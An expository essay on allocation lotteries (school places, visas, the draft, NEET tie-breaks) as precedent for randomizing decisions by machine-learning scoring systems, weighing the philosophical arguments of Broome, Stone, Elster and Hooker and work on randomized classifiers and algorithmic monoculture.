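# Public lotteries for scarce places as a precedent for randomized AI allocation

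## What an allocation lottery is, and when an AI system might need one

An allocation lottery gives a scarce good, or a burden, to people picked at random from an eligible group. Governments have used lotteries to fill school places, grant visas and draft soldiers. Some computer scientists and philosophers now propose that AI systems that score people for scarce goods should also leave part of the decision to chance.

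Suppose a city runs a job-training programme with 25 places, and 100 people apply. A model estimates the chance that the training will get each applicant into work, and the city plans to admit the 25 with the highest scores. The first 19 are clearly ahead and the last 60 clearly behind, but the scores of the 21 in between differ by less than the model's error. These 21 are competing for six places, and the differences between their scores may mean nothing. The city could admit the top six of them anyway, pay caseworkers to interview all 21, or draw six names at random, which would give each of the 21 a 6 in 21 chance, about 29%.

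### Scores, cut-offs and the borderline band

The score is the number the model gives a person. Such models are built by machine learning, in which programmers supply records of people whose outcomes they already know, and a program adjusts a formula until its results match those outcomes as closely as possible. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, worked through an example from Swiss unemployment records of 2003. Their models used age, place of residence, education, previous job and income to estimate each person's chance of staying out of work for at least a year. Of the quarter with the highest scores, about 63% did stay out of work that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. The scores therefore helped predict long unemployment, but more than a third of the people in the top quarter were not out of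 work for a year.

Predicting a risk and handing out a resource are separate steps, as *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) points out, even when the software returns only the final list of winners. The two steps are usually linked by a cut-off, the score at which the places run out. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), standard practice in machine learning is to give the available places to the people with the highest predictions. The cut-off therefore depends on supply. If the city paid for 30 places, the cut-off would fall, even though nothing about any applicant had changed. A medical threshold doesn't depend on supply in this way. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* gives the example of UK guidelines that recommend doctors consider a statin when a patient's predicted risk of heart disease reaches 10%. No patient goes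 without a statin because somebody else scored higher, and a lottery has no purpose when people aren't competing for the good.

The borderline band is the group of people whose scores lie too near the cut-off for the model to order them reliably. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) offers one way to find it, which is to put a range of plausible values around each candidate's estimate. If two ranges overlap, the evaluator lacks the evidence to call one candidate better. In the training case, the band would be the 21 people whose ranges include the cut-off. But most clinical prediction models give only a single figure for each patient, according to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, and developers built many of them on too little data, which makes the individual figures unstable. A hospital that wanted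 to draw lots only inside the band would first have to measure the band's width.

Better data would narrow the band, but only up to a point. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) finds that even the best score the available data could support has limited accuracy. If everyone's chance is one half given their records, no way of choosing from those records can be right more than half the time. No amount of computing can separate people whose records are the same, even if their outcomes differ. Jain and colleagues note, for example, that in a standard set of US census data, 95% of people have a recorded profile that occurs among both high earners and low earners.

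### Three kinds of lottery and their rivals

In an equal lottery, every eligible person has the same chance. The American Diversity Visa programme comes close. It offers up to 50,000 visas a year by random selection among entrants from countries that send few immigrants. Hersch and Rowe report in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks* that about 13 million people applied in 2020.

A weighted lottery gives people with stronger claims a better chance of a place, but no guarantee. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987), a survey of lotteries, describes Georgia's 1832 land lottery, in which each citizen had one chance and orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families had two. It also reports that West German medical schools made an applicant's chance of admission proportional to their points.

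A tie-break lottery is a draw held only among people who are tied on the other criteria. India's national medical entrance exam, NEET, has had one since 2025. According to OrissaPost's report on the official bulletin, if two candidates are still tied after their marks in biology, chemistry and physics and their ratios of wrong to right answers are compared, a "random process" guided by an independent expert committee breaks the tie. A draw inside the borderline band is also a tie-break lottery, but it uses a looser standard for what counts as a tie.

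The weighted lottery for the 100 applicants copies Georgia's, giving two tickets to each person in the upper half of the list and one to each person in the lower half.

| Rule | 5th applicant | 22nd | 38th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by score | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal lottery among all 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Weighted lottery among all 100 | about 32% | about 32% | about 32% | about 18% |
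| Draw within the borderline band | 100% | 29% | 29% | 0% |

Ranking by merit or need uses all the accurate information in the score, but people must agree on what the score should measure. Elster points out that "need" is ambiguous, since the person who would benefit most from a good is not always the person who is worst off. An equal lottery avoids disagreement about what to measure once somebody has settled who is eligible, but a weighted lottery doesn't, because somebody has to set the weights. A tie-break lottery postpones the disagreement until the agreed criteria run out.

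A queue sorts people by when they arrived. Hersch and Rowe argue that queues suit bottlenecks, where everyone will eventually get the good and only waiting time has to be shared out, as with Covid vaccines in 2021. Under lasting scarcity, the people at the back of a queue wait forever, so the allocator is distributing the chance of getting the good at all. Price sorts people by what they can and will pay. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, prefers a lottery to an auction among people with equal claims because the lottery shuts out unjust influences, and wealth is the obvious one. Under official discretion, a caseworker may notice things that no score records, but Elster observes that this freedom also lets officials play favourites or punish enemies, and gives applicants a reason to bribe them. An allocator can combine any of these methods with a lottery. Elster reports that Israel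 ranked applicants for public housing by points and then held separate lotteries, offering the better housing in the lottery for applicants with many points.

Drawing lots within a band still leaves sharp drops in applicants' chances at the band's edges. In the training case, the 25th and 26th applicants now have equal chances, but the 19th is certain of a place while the 20th has a 29% chance, and the 41st has none. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, measured this effect using peer-review data from two computer science conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under the lottery designs now in use, changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose chances that rise steadily with the score. In their small example, four candidates for two places receive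 chances of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

### When nothing in the data justifies the choice

A computer can always use some fixed rule to decide. According to the education news site Careers360, the older tie-break rules for NEET, India's medical entrance exam, ended by preferring the older candidate and then the lower application number. That last step always produces an answer, but it has no bearing on who would make a good doctor. So "the system cannot decide deterministically" has to mean that the system can pick, but nothing in the data justifies picking one person over the other. There are four such cases.

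- **Exact ties:** two or more people have the same score, and the places run out among them.
- **Differences smaller than the error:** the scores differ, but by so little that a fresh sample of data could easily reverse the order.
- **Equally good models that disagree:** several models are about equally accurate overall, yet they decide differently about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.
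- **Fairness conditions that no fixed cut-off meets:** fairness requires that a slightly weaker claim still earn some chance, and a cut-off gives it none.

Exact ties are common when scores are coarse, but rare when they run to several decimal places. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied a selective American university where admissions officers saw each applicant's predicted chance of admission only as a grade from 1 to 10. The experiment included 19,545 applications, so thousands of people must have shared a grade. The university did not use the grades as a cut-off, but if it had, it would have needed another rule to choose among applicants with the same grade.

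Elster gives two reasons for using a draw as that further rule, rather than height or application number. People will work to acquire any trait that wins them the good, if they can, and traits they cannot change tend to go along with other advantages. Tall people, for instance, already earn more. He also counts as a draw any event that the parties can neither foresee nor influence, such as which way a stranger ahead on the road will turn. An application number fails this test wherever the office issues numbers in order of registration, because the rule then favors people who heard early and had the forms ready.

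Score differences smaller than the error are not enough on their own to justify a lottery, because the 20th applicant may still be a slightly better bet than the 40th. Goldberg and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that if a funder has a complete probability model of its data, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as any draw. The expected result of a draw is an average over the fixed choices it might produce, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Their case for randomizing applies to a funder that has no probabilities it trusts and wants the best guarantee it can get if the true order of the candidates turns out to be the least favourable one the evidence allows. Elster gives a different reason, which is that interviews might well separate the 21 applicants, but the improvement may not be worth the cost. Either way, the city needs some aim beyond the best average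 result from the scores it already has.

The admissions study also shows how much equally good models can disagree. Lee and colleagues trained two models with the same method on slightly different historical data. The models performed about equally well overall but gave more than 70% of applicants different grades. Such disagreement is greatest near the decision threshold, according to earlier work summarized in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), so it mostly affects people who are already borderline. Yet when the university chose at random which model's grade the officers saw, a more favourable grade did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read the whole file and treated the grade as one item in it. Arbitrary differences between models therefore matter most where the score decides the outcome without a human reader, and the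 argument for a lottery is strongest there.

The fairness argument for a lottery would hold even if the scores were perfect. Jain and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Broome, who defines a claim as a reason why a good is owed to a particular person. They imagine one kidney and two patients, whose chances of survival with it are 0.51 and 0.49. A cut-off would always give the kidney to the first patient, leaving the second with no chance because of a difference of two percentage points. An equal lottery does not satisfy Broome either, because he holds that the stronger claim should have the better chance. As a compromise for cases where claims are far apart, Jain and colleagues propose giving some places outright to the highest scorers and filling the rest by a weighted draw among people near the cut-off. With 100 applicants and 25 places, one version of this would admit the top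 12 or so and draw the remaining places among roughly the next 25. This draw includes more people than the model's error alone would justify, because how much to leave to chance is partly a moral choice here.

### Goods, burdens and what it means to accept a draw

Ashia Wilson, that paper's senior author, told MIT News that the amount of randomness would be up to the stakeholders in each allocation, and that how they decide is a separate research question. Whether they would accept any randomness is an empirical question, and acceptance can mean three things: people may call the rule fair when asked, the losers may comply with it by turning up for service or not suing, or the rule may survive elections and changes of minister.

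A lottery can be justified and still be unpopular. Saunders thinks that a lottery is justified among people with equal claims, and he wrote his defence after Brighton and Hove, in England, met a public outcry for allocating school places by lot. Careers360 reported that in March 2024, less than two months before that year's NEET examination, the testing agency scrapped a planned computerized draw of lots for ties. A random step returned in 2025 as the last resort, after every other criterion, and Careers360 lists it again for 2026. These changes don't show what the candidates thought of the draw.

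Lotteries for burdens also demand much more compliance than lotteries for goods. People who lose a draw for a school place don't have to do anything for the rule to work, but people who lose a draft lottery have to report for duty, and they may comply because the police enforce the draft. Elster tentatively found that societies have used lots more often to assign duties and burdens than to distribute scarce goods, although exemption from any burden can also be described as a good. Most proposals for AI concern goods such as job interviews, training and transplants. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, where each defendant is owed a judgement on the facts rather than a share of something scarce.

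How well a public lottery serves as a precedent depends a good deal on whether anyone had ranked the entrants beforehand. Elster imagines a class in which one in ten A papers receives a B at random. He argues that the students would insist on their correct grades because they know that a correct ranking exists. An AI system always produces a ranking. In the training case, the 22nd applicant may lose to the 38th, and may find out. Visa lotteries, whose entrants have no scores to compare, are little help in predicting how that applicant would react. The most useful precedents would be draws held after scoring, among people whose scores visibly differ, where the losers knew this and accepted the draw. Even these would not show whether people would accept a draw when a machine has done the scoring, or when the prize is a kidney rather than a place on a course. India's rule meets few of these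 conditions. It applies only when seven criteria have failed to separate two candidates, so its survival since 2025 is weak evidence about a draw among 21 people whom a computer has already ranked.

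## The arguments for and against deciding by lot

If the 22nd applicant for the training programme loses a place to the 38th, whether the 22nd has a grievance depends on what makes a draw fair. The philosopher John Broome argues that a draw is fair because it gives everybody with a claim some chance of having it met. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone (2010) argues that a draw keeps all reasons, good and bad, from affecting who wins, which is an advantage when no good reasons remain for choosing one person over another. Both arguments support a coin toss between two people with equal claims. They lead to different conclusions when one claim is stronger, and a model that scores people will nearly always score one higher.

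### Diamond's puzzle about the coin

Broome was responding in part to a puzzle that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967, which Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*. John Harsanyi had derived utilitarianism from a few axioms, one of which requires society to value a risky option at its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, A and B, in the same condition, and that saving either is worth 1. Giving A the dose is worth 1. Tossing a fair coin is also worth 1 (½ × 1 + ½ × 1), as is tossing a coin that favours A nine times in ten. By this measure, the hospital has no reason to prefer the fair coin to giving A the dose. Diamond thought that conflicted with people's feelings about justice. Goldberg and colleagues use the same averaging to prove that some fixed choice always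 does at least as well as a draw, so a person can accept their proof, agree with Diamond, and still want the draw.

One possible solution is to include how people were treated in the description of each outcome. Broome holds that unfair treatment is itself bad for a person, so "B dies after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "B dies because the hospital favoured A", and comparing the outcomes favours tossing the coin. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, finds it hard to believe that unfairness is itself bad for a person. He imagines a purely self-interested choice between two nearly identical lives, one of which has slightly more pleasure, friendship and achievement but also one small unfairness. He thinks the life with the unfairness is clearly the better one to have. If he is right, anyone who shares Diamond's intuition has to count fairness as a reason in its own right, separate from anybody's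 welfare.

### Broome's argument from claims

Broome set out his theory in a 1990 paper, also called *Fairness*, which Piller and Hooker both quote at length. The theory first separates claims from all other reasons for giving someone a good. In his example, an officer must send one soldier on a mission that will probably kill whoever goes. One soldier would do the job better than the others but is no likelier to survive. All of them have an equal claim to stay behind. The talent is a good reason for sending the talented soldier, but it doesn't weaken that soldier's claim, so fairness calls for a lottery with equal chances. Broome accepts that the importance of the mission may override fairness in this case.

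When claims conflict, Broome thinks fairness requires the allocator to satisfy them in proportion to their strength, so that equal claims get equal satisfaction, stronger claims get more, and weaker claims get some. He distinguishes claims from both ordinary reasons and rights. With ordinary reasons, such as the size of a benefit, an allocator adds them up and follows the heavier side. Rights usually work as barriers, so a hospital may not take your liver for somebody else, even if that person would benefit more from it. Broome thinks that weighing one person's claim against another's and discarding the lighter one would fail to respect the fact that they are separate people. Proportional satisfaction is easy with money, and Hooker agrees with the result. If a will leaves £400 to Jack and £800 to Jill, but the estate holds only £600, Jack should get £200 and Jill £400.

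If two patients have equal claims to a kidney, which can't be divided, the only way to treat them with perfect equality is to give it to neither. Broome accepts this because he thinks fairness depends only on how people fare relative to one another. But he also thinks claims create a separate duty to satisfy them, and letting both patients die would breach that duty. Somebody should therefore get the kidney, even though some unfairness is then unavoidable.

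A lottery reduces that unfairness. Each patient gets an equal chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", so fairness is partly achieved. Judged on fairness alone, a lottery is better than giving the good directly to one person but worse than giving it to no one. Whether to hold one depends on whether the benefit of giving someone the good outweighs the loss of fairness compared with withholding it. Piller points out that sometimes it doesn't. For example, two children who can't agree on a Sunday outing may both prefer to stay at home rather than risk seeing the other win a coin toss.

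Broome then extends the argument to unequal claims. If two equally hungry people should each have a 50% chance of some food, he finds it implausible that one of them should lose that chance entirely by becoming very slightly less hungry. He adds that if lotteries were right only for exact ties, the smallest difference between claims would outweigh fairness, and fairness matters more than that. Piller likes this second argument but admits that it begs the question against anyone who sees nothing unfair in letting the stronger claim win. Broome arrives at a weighted lottery, and Jain and colleagues turned its conditions into an algorithm. Broome was more cautious than the rule suggests, since he said that he did not mean "proportion" too precisely and recommended lotteries where claims are "equal or roughly equal".

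### Chance where reasons run out

Stone argues that a lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision, which he calls the sanitizing effect. An official choosing among equally matched candidates "on instinct" may really be choosing by accent or surname, and a draw makes that impossible. But a draw also excludes good reasons, which is a drawback whenever any remain. According to the review of Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his test is whether the bad reasons a lottery excludes outweigh the good ones.

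*Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (Stone, 2009) requires efficient outcomes, fair outcomes and fair treatment when people have equally strong claims. Suppose a hospital has two kidneys for three patients with equal claims, and an administrator gives them to the two who are family friends. A draw could have produced the same result, so the only fault is in the administrator's intentions, which are Stone's test of fair treatment. But intentions may not be a sufficient test. An administrator with no wish to favour anybody could work down the alphabet, and a patient called Young would never get a kidney. Broome's theory directly explains what is wrong with this, since Young has as strong a claim as anyone but no chance of a kidney.

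Elster, whose lectures on lotteries fed into his book *Solomonic Judgements* (1989), also argues from the limits of reason. Besides ties, and differences that would cost too much to detect, he discusses claims that nobody can compare. He asks how a hospital should rank a tax lawyer against a public defender by social usefulness, or a general against a factory worker by past contributions to society. A points system can produce an answer, but only if people accept the weights. The US Army used such a system in 1945 to decide which soldiers to send home, with weights based on a careful opinion survey. Elster thinks it succeeded because the main variable, contribution to the war effort, was easy to count and people agreed that it mattered most. He doubts that anybody could repeat this for transplants. An AI score that combines survival, waiting time and need also depends on such weights, whether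 or not anybody agreed to them.

Looking for better reasons can also do harm. In a custody dispute, a court may be able to find out which parent is slightly fitter, but only through months of litigation that hurt the child more than living with the fitter parent would help. Elster therefore favours tossing a coin when neither parent is clearly unfit.

His other main argument concerns incentives, and it applies even where a good criterion is available. An army that cares only about physical fitness might still draw lots so that nobody has a motive to maim himself. A medical school that values work experience might still draw lots because otherwise applicants would spend years collecting points for it. Incentives can also count against a lottery. People have little reason to prepare for a post filled at random, and if funders gave out research grants by pure chance, different people would apply.

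Stone argues that Elster's arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives all reduce to the sanitizing effect. This works well for bribery and favouritism but less well for the soldiers, since fitness is a good reason for selecting someone, and the army ignores it only because people can tamper with it.

These arguments also count against using a further criterion to break ties. Jølstad (2023) considers how a health service should choose between patients whom its primary criteria rank equally, and favours a lottery over secondary considerations. If a patient's age or number of children is a good enough reason to decide who gets treated, it is hard to see why it should be ignored until there is a tie.

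### If the weaker claim wins

Hooker objects to extending lotteries from equal claims to unequal ones by weighting the chances. In his example, a medicine can save either your life or his little finger, but is useless if divided. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, a proportional lottery gives him about one chance in a thousand of keeping the finger while you die. He asks how it could be right to take any such risk, and he doesn't think the problem depends on extreme numbers. If you deserve some good four times as much as he does, it seems to him completely fair that you should have it without a draw, which he would win 20% of the time. He also explains more simply why lotteries are fair when claims are equal. Equal chances are the nearest substitute when equal shares are impossible, a reason that doesn't support weighted lotteries.

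Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery in the finger case. Every way of deciding between unequal claims loses some fairness. Giving the good to the stronger claimant denies the weaker one the chance they were due, and a weighted lottery risks leaving the stronger claim unmet. If the claims are 51 to 49, denying someone a 49% chance is a large loss, and a win for the weaker claimant would be only slightly unfair. At 90 to 10, the lost chance is small and a win for the weaker claimant would be seriously unfair, so Piller would hold a draw only in the close case. He prefers to test this on two colleagues, one of whom can go home early, because the benefit is the same whoever gets it. If one did nearly all the work, a draw that sent the other home would seem wrong. If one did only slightly more, a weighted draw seems a good way to decide.

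This solves Broome's problem with the finger case, but it brings back something he objected to. Somewhere between 51 to 49 and 90 to 10, the weaker claimant's chance has to drop to zero, even though claims just on either side of that point hardly differ. One remedy would be a lottery in which chances fall faster than claims do. If chances were proportional to the squares of the claims, the weaker claimant would have about a 48% chance at 51 to 49 and a 1% chance at 90 to 10, while someone who stood to lose a finger would win against someone who stood to lose their life about once in a million draws. Broome's loose use of "proportion" may leave room for such a rule, but he would have to explain why squares are fairer than plain proportions, and he doesn't do so in his argument.

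Elster tested Broome's proposal on a case in which ten kidneys have to go to ten of twenty patients. Ten patients are old and would each live five more years with a kidney, and ten are young and would each live twenty more. If chances are proportional to the years gained, each old patient has one chance in five and each young patient four in five. Most of the winners could still be old by bad luck, so Elster suggests separate draws for the two groups, with exactly two old and eight young patients getting kidneys. That yields 170 years of life, compared with 200 if all ten kidneys went to the young and an average of 125 under an equal lottery. Even with separate draws, Elster tentatively rejects the proposal. Once a hospital has chosen need as its criterion, he finds it perverse to refuse a kidney to some very needy patients while giving one to others who need it much less, and he expects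 the needy losers to find this monstrously unjust.

Yet Elster rejects winner-takes-all in another close case. One of two men is the father of a child, with probabilities of 51% and 49%, and somebody has to pay child support. He thinks it absurd to make the likelier man pay everything, and would either split the payments or draw lots. The difference may be that the kidney patients have claims of known and unequal strength, whereas only one of the men is the father and the court cannot tell which. AI predictions often resemble the paternity case, because a score of 0.51 usually means that it is uncertain whether the patient will survive.

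### Measuring claims

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood argue that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for a lottery. They say Broome rules out the methods that might help by warning against relying on authorities and rules, and they conclude that fairness does not require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Piller answers that Broome warned only that experts may be biased, and did not deny that they could judge how strong a claim is. He also thinks some claims are easy to measure. For example, if one person worked nine hours on a shared task and another worked one, the ratio is obvious.

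In harder cases, Piller suggests picking the weight at random from a range. He can't say exactly how much worse it is to lose an arm than a finger, but he would give the stronger claim a weight somewhere between 75% and 98%. In practice, this still assigns a precise chance. If every number in that range is equally likely, the person about to lose an arm has an overall chance of 86.5%, the same as in a single draw with that weight.

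Jain and colleagues reply that the difficulty affects every method of allocation, including straight ranking. This is only partly true, because a ranking needs only the order of the claims, while a weighted lottery also needs their ratios. Suppose two applicants score 60 and 40. Adding 100 points to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but moves their chances in a proportional lottery from 60% and 40% to about 53% and 47%. A programmer's arbitrary choice of scale would decide how much the stronger claim counts. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, describes Broome's rule as depending on the relative strength of claims, which many scores don't measure.

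Small errors, however, distort a weighted lottery much less than a ranking. If a model gives two patients who need the same kidney survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49, and the true figures are the other way round, a weighted lottery sets each patient's chance of getting the kidney wrong by two percentage points, while a ranking is certain to give it to the wrong patient. Poor measurement is therefore a reason to distrust exact weights, but near the cut-off it is an even better reason to distrust the ranking.

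### What the loser gets

The philosopher David Wasserman has questioned whether a chance is worth anything to the person who loses. After the draw, the loser has no kidney and no chance of one. Tim Henning, whom Piller quotes, denies that a chance of satisfaction is any kind of substitute for satisfaction. If they are right, having had a chance in the lottery gives the loser no "surrogate satisfaction".

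Piller thinks this misreads Broome. On his reading, the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness but doesn't satisfy the loser's claim at all. Giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whatever the chances are worth. Broome's wording doesn't fully support this reading. Broome writes in the 1990 paper that a lottery meets the requirement only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim, and Piller has to call that passage ambiguous. Also, if chances were worth nothing to anybody, it would be hard to explain why equal chances matter more than equal treatment in some trivial respect.

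Bradley (2014), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, defends the idea that chances have value, and that each additional bit of chance is worth less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a chance is its square root. Giving one patient the kidney outright is then worth 1 to that patient and 0 to the other, while a fair coin toss is worth about 0.71 to each, or 1.41 in total. This would solve Diamond's puzzle without appealing to fair treatment, and Bradley argues that the same hypothesis explains the typical choices in the Ellsberg paradox, where people avoid bets with unknown odds. But this value exists before the draw, and Wasserman's doubt is about what remains afterwards. Elster observes that equal chances may seem acceptable while the coin is in the air, but that once it lands the loser may protest that they never had a fair hearing.

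### An excuse for officials

Some critics object that a lottery may let officials avoid hard decisions that they have a duty to make. Elster reports that one critic called the custody lottery "callous, an evasion of responsibilities". He also cites an argument that the legal scholar John Coons mentions for the law's refusal to allow compromise verdicts. Ruling against decent people is unpleasant, and if judges could avoid it, "more and more cases will begin to seem close". Similarly, an agency that dislikes defending its rejections has a motive to widen the borderline band. It would be less able to do so if it had to set the band from the model's measured error before seeing who had applied.

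Elster replies that applicants have a right to equal concern and respect, but no right to a fine-tuned evaluation. That seems too broad as a general rule. Piller describes a teacher who secretly marks essays by rolling dice. The teacher treats all the students the same, and so is fair by Broome's definition, but the students still have a legitimate complaint because the teacher owed them a reading of their work. Whether a lottery evades a duty therefore depends on what the applicants were owed. If the city owed all 100 training applicants a proper look at their files, it can meet that duty before it holds the lottery.

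Elster also says that the basic reason for using lotteries is honesty. He cites research in which people who had made a close decision later rearranged the arguments so that their choice looked clearly better. An official who must give reasons for choosing the 25th applicant over the 26th will find some, but they may have had nothing to do with the choice. If the place is drawn by lot, the official can at least tell the 26th applicant the real reason for the outcome.

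A lottery might also take pressure off governments to provide more places, since an orderly draw can make a shortage look acceptable. Broome's account of fairness does not count such a shortage as unfair. Hooker imagines owing Jack and Jill £50 each and burning the money instead of paying them. Broome would call this fair, because each gets the same, but still wrong, because it breaches a separate duty to satisfy claims. Hooker would make that duty part of fairness, so that fairness requires satisfying claims proportionally and as fully as possible. On his account, a city that could easily pay for 30 training places but drew lots for 25 would be treating the losers unfairly, however well it ran the draw.

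### Two pairs of patients

The disagreement is easiest to see with numbers. In the earlier kidney example, the close pair had survival chances of 0.51 and 0.49. Jain and colleagues compare it with a distant pair, with chances of 0.99 and 0.01, to show the force of Hooker's objection. Suppose that hospitals face 10,000 pairs of each kind, that nobody survives without the kidney, and that the strength of a claim is the chance of survival with it.

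| Rule | Close pair: weaker patient's chance of the kidney | Close pair: expected survivors | Distant pair: weaker patient's chance of the kidney | Distant pair: expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ranking | 0% | 5,100 | 0% | 9,900 |
| Weighted lottery | 49% | 5,002 | 1% | 9,802 |
| Equal lottery | 50% | 5,000 | 50% | 5,000 |

In 10,000 pairs of either kind, the weighted lottery saves 98 fewer lives than ranking. The weaker patient wins 4,900 times in the close pairs, and each win lowers the chance of a survivor by 0.02. In the distant pairs the weaker patient wins only 100 times, but each win lowers that chance by 0.98. So the total number of deaths can't explain why the lottery seems reasonable for the close pair and outrageous for the distant one. The two cases differ in how much fairness is gained for the 98 lives lost, since the weaker patient gets a 49% chance in the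 close pair and a 1% chance in the distant one. That supports Piller's judgement that a draw is worth holding only when claims are close. Far more lives are lost in between. With survival chances of 0.75 and 0.25, a weighted lottery would save 1,250 fewer lives than ranking in 10,000 pairs.

In both pairs, Stone's theory favors the patient more likely to survive, provided the estimates are accurate and survival is a proper reason for choosing. Piller reports that, for Stone, impartiality requires choosing the patient with the stronger claim. But if the doctors' estimates can be wrong by five points, there is no good reason to prefer either patient in the close pair, and Stone's argument supports an equal lottery between them. It could support a wider lottery if the scores were badly biased, because the lottery would then exclude bad reasons as well as good ones.

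Broome's theory supports a draw for the close pair even if the figures are exact. For the distant pair, the answer depends on what the patients have a claim to. If they have a claim to survival, the second patient's claim is tiny, and on Piller's reading the first should get the kidney without a lottery. If they have a claim to treatment, as he allows they might, their claims are equal and fairness requires an equal lottery. That lottery would lose 4,900 lives, and Broome could say that such a large loss overrides fairness.

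In the training programme, Stone's argument applies to the 21 applicants whom the model can't reliably order, and it would apply to fewer if the model improved. Under Broome's argument, the 26th applicant would still get a chance even if the model made no mistakes.

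## Randomized classifiers: the theory and the simulations

A classifier is a program that sorts people into groups, such as "admit" and "reject". The computer scientists Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a fair classifier should treat similar people similarly. A plain yes or no is too coarse for this, so their classifier gives each person a probability and then draws the answer. This reason for randomizing involves neither claims nor officials' motives. Their classifier is a randomized decision rule, meaning any rule that turns a person's data into a chance of getting the good and then holds a draw.

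### Similar people, similar chances

The condition starts from a distance between people, d(x, y), which is close to 0 when x and y are alike in everything that matters for the task and close to 1 when they are very different. It then requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where M(x) is the set of probabilities that the classifier gives x, and D measures how far apart two such sets are. If the only outcomes are yes and no, D is the difference between the two people's chances. Two applicants who are 0.1 apart may therefore differ by at most ten percentage points in their chances.

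Suppose two applicants for training score 0.499 and 0.501, and the city defines the distance between them as the difference in their scores, 0.002. A cut-off at 0.5 rejects the first applicant and admits the second, so their chances differ by 1, which is 500 times what the condition allows. Moving the cut-off would only separate some other close pair. If the city instead admitted each person with a probability equal to their score, the chances would be 49.9% and 50.1%, and the condition would hold.

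The condition would also hold if everybody had a 25% chance, so the city can't use it alone to decide whom to prefer. Dwork and colleagues have the decision-maker assign a loss to each outcome for each person. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds the probabilities with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

The harder problem is choosing the distance. If the scores are biased, the difference between them is a poor measure, because it would place similar people far apart. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply the measure, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying it was one of the hardest parts of their proposal. The city may find it no easier to decide how alike two applicants are than to decide how strong their claims are.

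### Equal error rates

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote that paper, later arrived at randomization in a different way with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines a condition called equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same error rates for every group. Among people who would succeed, the classifier must admit the same share of each group, and likewise among people who would fail.

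A separate cut-off for each group usually can't achieve both. Suppose group A's scores are fairly accurate, so that a cut-off admits 80% of those who would succeed and 20% of those who would fail. Group B's scores are less accurate, and the best cut-off admits 70% and 30%. Moving B's cut-off raises or lowers both figures together, so no cut-off gets B to 80% and 20%. But the city can bring A down to B's level by deciding a third of A's cases with a fair coin. A's rates then become ⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70% and ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 50% = 30%.

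This draw has little to do with Broome's argument. It makes decisions about group A less accurate without making those about group B more accurate. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) describes it as naive randomization of part of the advantaged group, and says that researchers have found such results discouraging. In its own tests, collecting more information about some people worked better. Hardt, Price and Srebro also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only the people who would succeed. Separate cut-offs can satisfy this condition without randomness, so this argument for chance applies only if one insists on equalizing both rates.

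### The same refusal five times

The argument from predictive multiplicity again concerns individuals. It starts from the fact that many different models can be about equally accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film, which presents four conflicting accounts of a murder. Researchers now use "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. Just shuffling the order of the training records can produce a different member of the set, and the 22nd applicant may win under one model and lose under another.

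Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, think that "arbitrary" is usually the wrong complaint about such a decision. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. A manager who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense, but they argue that applicants have no general right to be judged by an employer who pursues its interests competently. The moral problem begins when one rule spreads across a whole sector. Someone with the wrong shoelaces can try another firm when managers have different quirks, but a single program that replaces all the managers repeats its mistakes about the same people everywhere.

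The systemic exclusion rate is the share of people whom every one of several decision-makers turns down. Suppose five employers each interview 30% of the same 100 applicants. If all five use the same model and cut-off, they refuse the same 70 people, including those just below the cut-off, and the rate is 70%. If every applicant instead had an independent 30% chance with each employer, each applicant's risk of five refusals would be 0.7⁵, and the rate would fall to about 17%.

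Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the number of jobs hasn't changed. The five employers hold 150 interviews either way. With a shared model, 30 people get five interviews each, while independent draws would give about 83 people at least one. But if each employer has one vacancy, 95 people end up without a job in both cases. They also work through a case with three candidates and two firms that hire in turn. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate has a one-third chance of missing out whether the firms share a ranking (2 of 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of 36 possible pairs). They grant that an interview can bring practice or confidence, but think it is usually worth little without the job.

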